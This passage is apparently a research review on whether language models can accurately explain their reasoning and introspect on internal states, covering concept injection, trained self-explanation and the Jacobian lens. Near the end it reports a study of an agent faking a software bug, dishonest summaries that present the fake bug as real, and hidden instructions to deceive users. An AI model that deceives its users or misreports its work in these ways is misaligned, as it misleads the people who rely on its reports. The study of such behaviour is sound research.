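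Models also do badly when asked directly about the influence. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint at the end and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. They had selected the questions so that the right reply was yes about half the time, but the model said yes 8.6% of the time.

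Asking a model for a more careful explanation can make the explanation less accurate. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their verdict on a text by editing the text so that the verdict would change. When the researchers had the models first pick out the words that looked like evidence, the edits became smaller and closer to what people would change, but they reflected the models' actual behavior less well.

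### What an omission can't show

Suppose a model chooses (C) because of the expert's opinion and then explains that (C) fits the dates in the question. It may have built this explanation from the question and the answer alone. Or the expert's opinion may have affected the explanation without appearing in it, perhaps by making it sound more certain. Both would produce the same text, so Eftekharizadeh argues that no number of transcripts can show which happened.

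A mention of the expert's sentence would not settle the question either, because the sentence is still in the conversation when the model explains itself. The model could reread it and guess that it had mattered, as any other reader could.

The proposed test keeps the answer fixed and changes the model's internal representation of the cue, here the expert's opinion. If the explanation depends on that representation, replacing "the expert said C" with "the expert said D" inside the model should move the explanation toward what it would have been if the expert had said D. It should also move the explanation further in that direction than a similar replacement that contains no information about which option the expert chose. This comparison is needed because almost any disturbance inside a network changes its output somewhat.

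Eftekharizadeh tried three versions of this test, and each at first seemed to show that the explanation used the cue. One version tested whether a small set of components was responsible for most of the cue's effect on the explanation. The effect was somewhat concentrated, but not enough to distinguish those components from ones that matter for producing text in general.

Another test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the measured output by 0.194, but copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, not from the information about the expert they carried. In a cleaner comparison, the difference between the two effects was indistinguishable from zero.

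The most precise version began by finding a direction in the model's activations, meaning a weighted combination of their numbers, that indicated which option the expert had named. The directions found this way scored between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, on questions not used to find them. Eftekharizadeh then erased the direction at the point where the model gives its answer and measured how the probabilities for the first word of the explanation changed.

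They hardly changed. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's opinion in the text. Most of that small effect was unrelated to the expert, because when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the record of which option the expert had named and repeated the procedure, the resulting meaningless direction reproduced 61 to 76% of it. An ordinary random direction, used as a control, would not have revealed this problem. There was no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B, and in Qwen3-8B, replacing the combination instead of erasing it had about 0.01% of the full effect.

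The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass the test when the combination was replaced, though not when it was erased. But the replacement changed the model's activations about three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other, so the size of that change may explain the result.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that access to the cue is "not established", which is weaker than saying that there is none. Each edit in the last test changed one combination of numbers, in one layer, at one position, so the explanation could still depend on the cue by another route. The explanation does respond to some extent when the sentence itself names another option, since the percentages above are fractions of that response. But the expert then also contradicts the answer that the model has to justify, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes causes the response.

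The result gives reason for caution about evidence from inside a model as well as about the model's explanations. Researchers may be able to read information about a cause almost perfectly from a model's activations even when the explanation makes no detectable use of it.

### Training models to report their reasons

To reward accurate explanations, a developer has to know what the accurate ones are, and two groups found different ways to learn this.

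In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini learn random preferences from examples of choices and then describe those preferences. The examples included 50 choices for each of 100 characters. Atkinson and colleagues later adopted the same design.

They also trained the models to report the weights, using the correct weights for half the characters as examples, and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models' reports about 100 new characters for whom they had instilled no preferences, so the models chose according to what they already assumed about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and those that best fitted their choices.

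| What the researchers tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, reports by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled preferences, after practice on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is the baseline, from the original models, which had not learned the preferences. Their guesses were nearly worthless, so common sense can't explain the results in the rows below. The trained models come close to the best correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people, about 0.80.

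The results for new characters are harder to interpret, because a model could now be guessing the weights from common sense. It might assume that a poor man wants cheap cereal, then rely on that assumption both to choose the cheap one and to report a high weight on price. Practice may mainly have taught it to express such assumptions as numbers between −100 and 100. Researchers could check this by asking a different model to guess the weights, as Nisbett and Bellows asked outsiders about the job application. Plunkett and colleagues compared each model only with itself before practice. They also didn't test whether the skill extends beyond choices of this kind.

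Li and colleagues trained a copy of a model to answer questions about the original, which they kept unchanged, with separate training for each of three tasks. They obtained the correct answers by experimenting on the original model's internals.

In one task, the copy received a direction from the original's activations, inserted as though it were a word, and had to describe the texts in which that direction was active. For a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names". In another, the copy had to predict the original's output if activations from one sentence replaced those in another. For example, it might have to predict whether the original would still complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France", or with "Italy", after activations from "Rome is the capital of" were inserted. In the remaining task, the one about hints, the copy had to predict whether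 the original's answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The next table shows how often each explainer got the whole answer exactly right on the last two tasks, where the model being explained was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

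In the task of describing directions, the model being explained was Llama-3.1-8B. A language model judge scored how well each description matched a reference description. On directions not in its training data, the trained copy averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 59 for a method that looked up the most similar direction in the training data and repeated its description. The trained copy also described whole activations, a kind of input it had not seen in training, better than either alternative. But Li and colleagues trained each task separately, so their results don't show that learning to explain one thing helps a model explain another.

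Some newer evidence suggests that training can carry over to different settings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the carry-over in earlier work as narrow, for example from one format of hint to another. Its models were trained to predict how their behavior would change if the situation were different. Afterward they also did substantially better on questions about planted hints, which their training had not included.

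### Access to the process or a learned correlation?

A trained explainer could do well without any information about what happened in the model. Hints probably change more answers to hard questions than to easy ones, and an explainer could learn patterns like this as an outside observer would. Using only outside knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B was right about the effect of hints on Qwen3-8B 58% of the time. The more interesting result is that Qwen3-8B was right 25 percentage points more often when it explained itself.

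That advantage may come from simulating another run. The trained copy still shares most of what the original learned, so it may be able to work out what it would answer without the hint and compare that with the answer given with the hint. This would use its own processing, but not to report on the finished run. A person who says "I would have bought it anyway" may be doing the same thing.

The explainer also doesn't have to be the same model as the one it explains. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, described the directions in Llama-3.1-8B as well as the trained copy did. The far larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, scoring 64, but it reached 74 when the researchers first fitted a translation between the two models' activations. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to those of the model being explained. Researchers disagree about whether to call this privileged access.

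Another experiment makes pure imitation less likely. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on slightly inaccurate explanations, which described an earlier version of the model or a similar model from another family. A model that only imitated its training examples should have kept describing that other model, but the explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behavior better. When further training changed the behavior, the explanations changed too, although the researchers had not updated the examples. This happened only while the examples stayed reasonably close to the model's actual behavior. This effect is useful in practice because methods like the one in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) work out the correct answers only once, from the model before training.

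In these models, a change in the explanation leads to a change in behavior, and vice versa. That is a large part of what a faithful report requires, but the report must also describe the procedure that produced the behavior. Most of this training checks explanations against what a model would do if its input were different, and two different procedures can give the same answer for every input. If 36 became 37, the answer would become 96 whether the model carried a 1 or combined an estimate with a last digit. A model that used the estimate could learn to predict every such change and still say that it had carried the 1.

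To correct that explanation, training would have to include questions for which the two procedures give different answers, such as whether replacing "6 plus 9" with "1 plus 2" inside the model would give 83 or 93. Li and colleagues' task about replaced activations used questions of this type, but about facts such as capital cities instead of sums. The trained copy got 64% of the answers exactly right. Each answer predicted the result of only one replacement, so a person would still have to work out the model's procedure from many such predictions.

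## Can language models detect and name their own internal states?

To explain how it reached an answer, a model has to describe a process with several steps. Reporting its current state, such as whether the concept of bread is active in its layers, might be easier. Hints planted in the conversation are a poor test of this ability because the model can reread them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic therefore planted concepts directly in the model's activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes this method, called concept injection, and its first results.

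### Planting a concept

To find a pattern for bread, Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the model's activation in one layer just before it began to answer. He subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words, leaving roughly the part specific to bread. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only three. If the activation for bread is (5, 2, 1) and the average is (2, 2, 3), the pattern is (3, 0, −2).

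The test took place in a separate conversation that never mentioned bread. Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. He added the bread pattern, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations in one layer from just before this question until the end of the reply. At a strength of 2, an activation of (1, 4, 2) would become (7, 4, −2). In other runs, he asked the same question but left the activations unchanged.

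He counted a reply as a success if it was coherent and claimed to detect a thought before correctly naming the injected concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models at the time, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the company's released models reported an injection in 100 runs without one.

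The order matters here, with the model claiming to detect a thought before it names one. A model with the bread pattern in its activations is more likely to say "bread" whatever the question is, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model detected it. The pattern has no such obvious link to the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and when the model produces them, it has not yet written anything about bread that it could read back.

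Most trials failed, usually because the model reported detecting nothing. In one such reply, after an injection of "ocean", it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the injection had influenced its wording even though it did not report detecting it. At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the reply. For example, with "dust" injected, the model claimed to perceive a speck of dust.

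Injecting a concept might make a model say yes more often to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and injection did not produce more yes answers. The model might also claim to detect a thought just to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. To test this, Lindsey told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

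### Four requirements for introspection

Lindsey's four requirements for calling a report introspective include accuracy and causal dependence on the state it describes, which are the two conditions for a faithful report. Another is that the causal route must be internal, which excludes cases where a model works out its state by reading what it has just written.

The fourth requirement is that the model represent the fact about its own state before putting it into words. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because that word has become the most likely one. The state would have caused a true report, but the model might never have represented the fact that it was thinking about love. Asking whether there is an injected thought makes this shortcut harder,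 but Lindsey considers the result only indirect evidence that the fourth requirement is met.

Another of his experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. He asked a model for the word that came to mind as it read a sentence, but supplied the reply himself, for instance "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, models usually called it an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and it made up reasons for thinking of it. Injecting a different word's pattern didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the pattern for "bread" after the supplied reply.

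The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. This resembles the case of the people who defended a choice of photograph they had never made, except that the experimenter changed the photograph they held, while Lindsey changed the model's record of what it was about to say.

### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

Lindsey's scoring requires a model both to detect an injection and to name it, so it cannot show how often a model detects an injection without naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored the two separately. They injected 821 concepts into two very large, openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and varied the layer and strength of the injection. They ran 61,575 trials on Qwen alone. In the table, the rates of reporting and naming count only coherent replies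 and come from the layer with the highest rate. The "apple" figures are the share of wrong guesses, across all layers, that were "apple".

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms in untouched runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The results depend heavily on the layer, and in the worst layers the models reported only about 4% of injections. There were also few runs without an injection. Even if Qwen's true false-alarm rate were 9%, it would produce no false alarms in 30 such runs about one time in 17. But no plausible false-alarm rate comes close to 53.9%.

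"Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models. Qwen may treat it as a default word, since it answers "apple" with 97% probability when asked to name a word. That doesn't explain Llama's guesses, because for Llama the probability is about 0.01%. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably detecting what it is. They argue that if the detection mechanism carried information about the concept, wrong guesses should at least be related to it. This argument is weaker than it looks because they told the grading program to accept any related word as correct, such as "food" for "hamburger", so a guess could count as wrong only if it was unrelated. Stronger evidence for their conclusion is that so many of the wrong guesses were the same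 word.

The timing of the guesses is better evidence. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies on average. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was in layer 20 and about 43 words when it was in layer 35. If the model already had the name when it reported the injection, correct names should have appeared as early as wrong guesses. The delay suggests that it first outputs "yes" and often follows it with a default word. It produces the correct name only if the injection, which continues throughout the reply, eventually overrides that default.

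A hint also affected the two abilities differently. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept's name, such as "Bread", even though it had nothing to do with the conversation. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Neither model reported an injection when the word appeared without one, so the models were not simply reacting to odd text in their own replies.

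Then they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen reported injections nearly as often as before. It mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers, as one would expect if the ongoing injection had been causing those mentions. But mentions did not drop significantly when the injection was in layers 20 to 40, which include the best layer for detection. Some information about the concept must have survived in the activations from the prompt.

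Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured information of this kind in *Latent Introspection* (2026). They injected a concept only during the early part of a conversation and later had the model choose among nine concepts. Its choices carried up to 1.66 bits about which concept was injected, roughly half of the 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects on a model's choice of words without the model recognizing it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. An earlier injection of "bread" could lead the model to pick "bread" from a list without recognizing that the concept had been injected.

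### Yes to hands and cows

Lindsey's control questions, such as whether a human can breathe underwater, were nothing like the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald tried questions that copied its form. They told Qwen that in half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. When they injected a concept at a strength where detection worked well, Qwen said yes 29% of the time. It also said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

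These rates are lower than the rate at which Qwen reported injections in the same layer, so the tendency to agree could account for a good part of its detections, but not all of them. In many other layers, Qwen, when injected, was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. It had no evidence about the other model, so its reports about itself in those layers deserve little trust.

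In an earlier version of their paper, the two researchers interpreted the gap between these questions, which appeared in only some layers, as evidence of direct access. They withdrew that interpretation after noticing that the question about another model came in a longer prompt. When they asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt, its reports became about as rare as they were for the question about the other model.

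Measures of introspection are often sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised Qwen-32B's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt. A similar document lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Introspection scores are therefore hard to interpret without the prompts used to obtain them.

### How Gemma 3 comes to say yes

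In the same month, Uzay Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google with 62 layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) divides the relevant features into "gates" and "evidence carriers".

The gates push the model toward answering "No", and they are most active when nobody has injected anything. The hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers lie mostly in the layers just after the injection, and each becomes more active as the injection moves the activations further in a particular direction. Active carriers suppress the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the push toward "No" fades and the model says that it detects a thought.

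The researchers tested this by injecting a concept and resetting the leading gates to their levels from a run without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the carriers' influence roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

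The researchers subtracted one concept's pattern from another's and injected the difference, then injected its opposite. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported both injections 23.3% of the time. This is hard to explain if some concept patterns just push the model toward "yes", because reversing such a pattern would push it toward "no".

The mechanism also fits the finding that models notice changes they can't name. Some carriers are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others are general. They all act on the same gates, and a suppressed gate looks much the same whichever carriers suppressed it. Naming the concept depends on largely different components in later layers. After the gates were reset, the model could still name the concept in 46.2% of trials when supplied with the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought",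 compared with 57.7% before the reset.

Nobody trained Gemma to detect injections, so the gates must have developed for some other reason. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injection in 42.3% of untouched runs, about as often as in injected ones. To find out when this changes, the researchers tested OLMo, whose developers published copies from each stage of training. OLMo first distinguished injected from untouched runs after a stage that trained it to prefer the better of two answers. Training on good answers alone did not have this effect.

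These models are probably more capable than tests with default prompts suggest. Researchers trained a single list of numbers and added it to Gemma's activations in every run. Gemma's detection rate for concepts not used in that training rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

### The dispute over privileged access

Before anyone had tried concept injection, researchers were already debating whether a model's advantage in explaining itself counts as privileged access. Qwen3-8B's advantage with hints is one example.

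Felix Binder and colleagues argued for privileged access in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first one's behavior. The first model still predicted its own replies more accurately than the second model predicted them, and the researchers concluded that the first model had information about itself that was not in the training data.

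In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald offered another explanation for why a model might predict itself better than other models can. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most, so it could predict itself well without introspecting. After accounting for similarity, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves.

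*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which the same three researchers wrote with Harvey Lederman, proposed a stricter standard. Under it, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. In one test, a model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature had been high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The researchers compared the model's accuracy with that of the same model, and of other models, when shown only the prompt and the sentence. A model with inside information should be more accurate than one without it, but a model can appear to introspect successfully and still fail this standard.

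Temperature is an unpromising subject for introspection because the software applies it after the model has computed its scores. The model can detect it only from its effect on the words, which an outsider can read just as well. An injected thought leaves no mark on the prompt, so an outsider who sees only the text has to guess whether the model will report it correctly. Lindsey finds the stricter definition of introspection more convincing than weaker ones, and his rule that a model must report the thought before naming it follows the same reasoning. He would call what Binder and colleagues studied self-modeling and keep "introspection" for access to current states.

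In May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel published the most demanding critique so far, *Can LLMs Introspect?* They accept that concept injection tests privileged access, but think introspection in the strong sense also requires a model to represent its own states as states. They compare this with reflection in programming, which lets a program examine its own state as well as use it. Every language model uses its activations, for example to judge whether a film review is positive, but that isn't called introspection.

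In Lindsey's test, the only unusual trials are those in which someone altered the model's activations, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

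This shows that these models' reports don't specifically track interventions on their activations. The reports could still depend on the models' internal states, because a prompt about an obsession changes those too. Singh and colleagues concede that a system could monitor its states correctly without knowing where they came from, and that a model that passed their test might not represent its states as internal states. They also don't attribute the strong notion of introspection to Lindsey, whose definition concerns what a model can do. They cite the work on Gemma as a first step toward the evidence they want, but gates that stop pushing toward "No" are still compatible with a simple alarm.

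In other studies, models didn't need any information about their internal states to do the task. Li Ji-An and colleagues used a model's activations to sort sentences into two groups, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well using only the input words. When they made the groups arbitrary, so that the meaning of the sentences no longer helped, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the larger group.

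They also argue that a model can learn to explain its own activations better than another model can because its layers already work with activations in that format, while the other model has to learn to translate them. In their view, this advantage follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of a separate ability to introspect. The earlier result that Llama-3.1-70B explained a smaller model much better once researchers had fitted a translation supports this explanation. The advantage is still useful to anyone who wants accurate explanations, whether or not it counts as introspection.

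### Reports of feelings

In some of Lindsey's examples, Claude did more than name the injected concept. After he injected a pattern for appreciation, it claimed an emotional response. The experiment supports Claude's report that a pattern was present and its identification of the subject, but doesn't test whether Claude had an emotional response. Claude also described injected thoughts as overly intense or as standing out unnaturally, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details.

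One of the injected words was "sadness". Its pattern comes from a model about to talk about sadness, so a model that correctly reports the injected thought has identified a topic. The model need not be sad, just as a person can write an encyclopedia entry on sadness in a cheerful mood.

A model saying yes when asked if it has an experience is also weak evidence that it has one. Qwen has no hands, but it often said that it could feel them after an unrelated word was injected. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes in 20% of runs without injection. Injection raised this to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

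A model's denials that it has internal states are no more informative than its claims to have them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which also suppresses correct reports. If so, a model trained to say it has no feelings would say so whether or not it had any.

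Whether these results bear on consciousness depends on what one means by it. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and speech, from phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience. Lindsey thinks his results could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness but do not directly address phenomenal consciousness. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the mind also represents that state, so the question Singh and colleagues raise would be central. On theories that tie consciousness to biology, detecting injections may be irrelevant.

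When researchers insert a pattern for "bread" into a language model's activations, they can compare the model's report with that pattern. To test a report of pain in the same way, they would have to know which activations, if any, amount to being in pain rather than just processing the word "pain". No one knows this for a language model.

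## How much of a language model's internal state can be put into words?

In ordinary use, a model's activations come from its own processing, not from concepts that researchers inject. To find out how much of what these activations contain the model could report, researchers need a way to search them for content that words can express.

In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two methods for putting a language model's internal state into words. The first isolates the part of an activation that makes the model more likely to say particular words. That part accounts for less than 10% of the activation's variance, a measure of how much its numbers vary. In the second, a trained model describes the activation in English, and another trained model recovers 60 to 80% of the variance from the description. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, and neither measures the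 share of its own processing that a model can explain.

### A shared workspace

The first method draws on global workspace theory, which goes back to a 1988 book by Bernard Baars. In this theory, the brain contains many specialized processors, such as those for vision or movement, that work in parallel and mostly don't share their results. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processors can read. A woman who notices a smell of smoke can name it, remember it and decide what to do about it. The signals that keep her balanced as she walks to the kitchen also guide what she does, but she can't describe them. The workspace holds very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

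Language models have no separate processors with a workspace between them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked whether training had nevertheless produced something that does the job of a workspace. They looked for states that a model can report, then tested whether the model also reasons with them.

### The Jacobian lens

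One method begins by measuring how a small change in an activation affects what the model says afterward. Suppose raising one number in a middle layer by 0.1 raises the final score for the word "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The effect per unit is 3 in the first text and 1 in the second, so the average is 2. Doing this for every number in the activation and every word in the vocabulary gives a table of average effects.

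The mathematical name for a table of such rates of change is a Jacobian, and the researchers call their method the Jacobian lens. For each layer l, they calculate

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Here h_l,t is the activation at layer l and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, they then calculate

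softmax(W · norm(J_l h))

The product J_l h estimates what the activation contributes, on average, to the last layer. The norm step rescales this estimate, W is the model's own table for turning a last-layer activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are the words this activation disposes the model to say, now or later.

Averaging over many texts reduces effects that are specific to one text. In one text, an activation about Spain might make "red" more likely only because the next sentence describes a flag. Over 1,000 texts, such effects largely cancel out, and the activation's general tendency to make "Spain" more likely remains.

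In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". It copied the sentence correctly. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words like "thinking" and "imagine". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers, then "seven".

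The lens shows interesting content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In the first third of the layers its lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they only show the next word of the output.

### Less than a tenth of the variance

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the activations. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so mixing enough of these directions could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of activations these mixtures can produce the J-space. The J-space part of an activation is the closest match to it within that set.

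The number 25 comes from adding word directions to the match until the next one improved it no more than a random direction would, which typically happened at around 25 in the middle layers. After subtracting the share of variance that the same number of random directions accounted for, those word directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance.

Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words tend to appear together. After the model had read just the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 appeared in the lens within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was apparently representing the category through its members. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any one time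 across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

A part of an activation that accounts for a small share of the variance can also be fairly long, because variance depends on squared lengths. If the J-space part has length 3 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 10, the J-space part accounts for 9/109 of the squared length, or about 8%, although it is almost a third as long as the rest.

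More importantly, variance doesn't measure what a part of the activation does. To test this function, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When it was about to say "soccer", they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, and it said "rugby". They also built patterns for whole concepts, as Lindsey had for concept injection, and split each into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part held a median of 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance. They then made the swap using only one part at a time.

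A second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to a spider and from a spider to 8. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6.

The table shows how often the exchanges succeeded. In the naming task, an exchange succeeded if the new item was among the model's top five candidates for the next word. In the two-step questions, the answer that fit the new concept had to rank first.

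| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part's share of the variance | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Exchange of the word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Exchange of the J-space part only | 59% | 61% |
| Exchange of the rest only | 5% | 28% |
| Exchange of the rest, with the concept's word directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming result follows partly from the method, because the researchers had selected these directions for their effect on what the model says. They also scaled all the changes in that task to the same size, so the 59% and 5% figures compare the two parts at equal strength. In an unmodified activation, the J-space part is much smaller than the other part.

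The two-step questions are stronger evidence, because the definition of the lens does not require the model to reason with the words it is disposed to say. Swapping the middle concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by about 17% of its depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8".

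### Results without the method

The lens can also show the steps of a calculation. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49. Ericsson and Simon expected people to be able to report intermediate results like these.

But the list doesn't show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. It could have carried digits, combined an estimate with a last digit, or retrieved a memorized sum, and "21" would appear on the list in each case. If the model can report only what the lens picks out, it could list its intermediate results correctly and still have only textbook knowledge of addition to draw on when asked how it added two of them. That would fit Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, though nobody appears to have applied the lens to that sum.

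The researchers found other information that a model uses without holding it in a reportable form. They gave Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue. It broke the lines at about the right place, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the text and the model answered 46. They then swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The swap changed the answer to 65, but it didn't move the line break when the model was asked to continue the text.

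So whether a model can put something into words may depend on whether it is asked. The model could bring the count into the J-space when a question required it, but the count it reported was a separate copy from the one that controlled its line breaks. An error in copying would make the report false even though the lines still broke in the right places.

A passage in Spanish gave a similar result. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model identify the passage as French and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. When the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

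### Removing the words

The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, find answers in a passage, judge whether text was positive or negative, and recognize ungrammatical sentences. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when they did this over the widest range of layers. It also did much worse at translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions without answer options, and sonnets, scoring well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

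The model's performance on school math problems fell far less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Presumably the written steps held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as mostly automatic and the others as needing flexible thought. They can't yet predict which tasks belong in which group, and they suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks survive would be true whatever the experiment found, so the list of results is more informative than the label "automatic".

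A model doesn't always say what it is able to say. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply to pick the one it normally rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens. The model still argued for the choice it had been given in 88% of cases, and it never argued for the one it normally preferred.

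There is some evidence that changing what a model would say can change what it does. In one study, researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks with questions like "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on good answers to them. They then tested it, without any such question, by having it summarize work in which an agent had faked a software bug. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. In a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, the same kind of removal undid only part of the improvement.

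### Descriptions of experience

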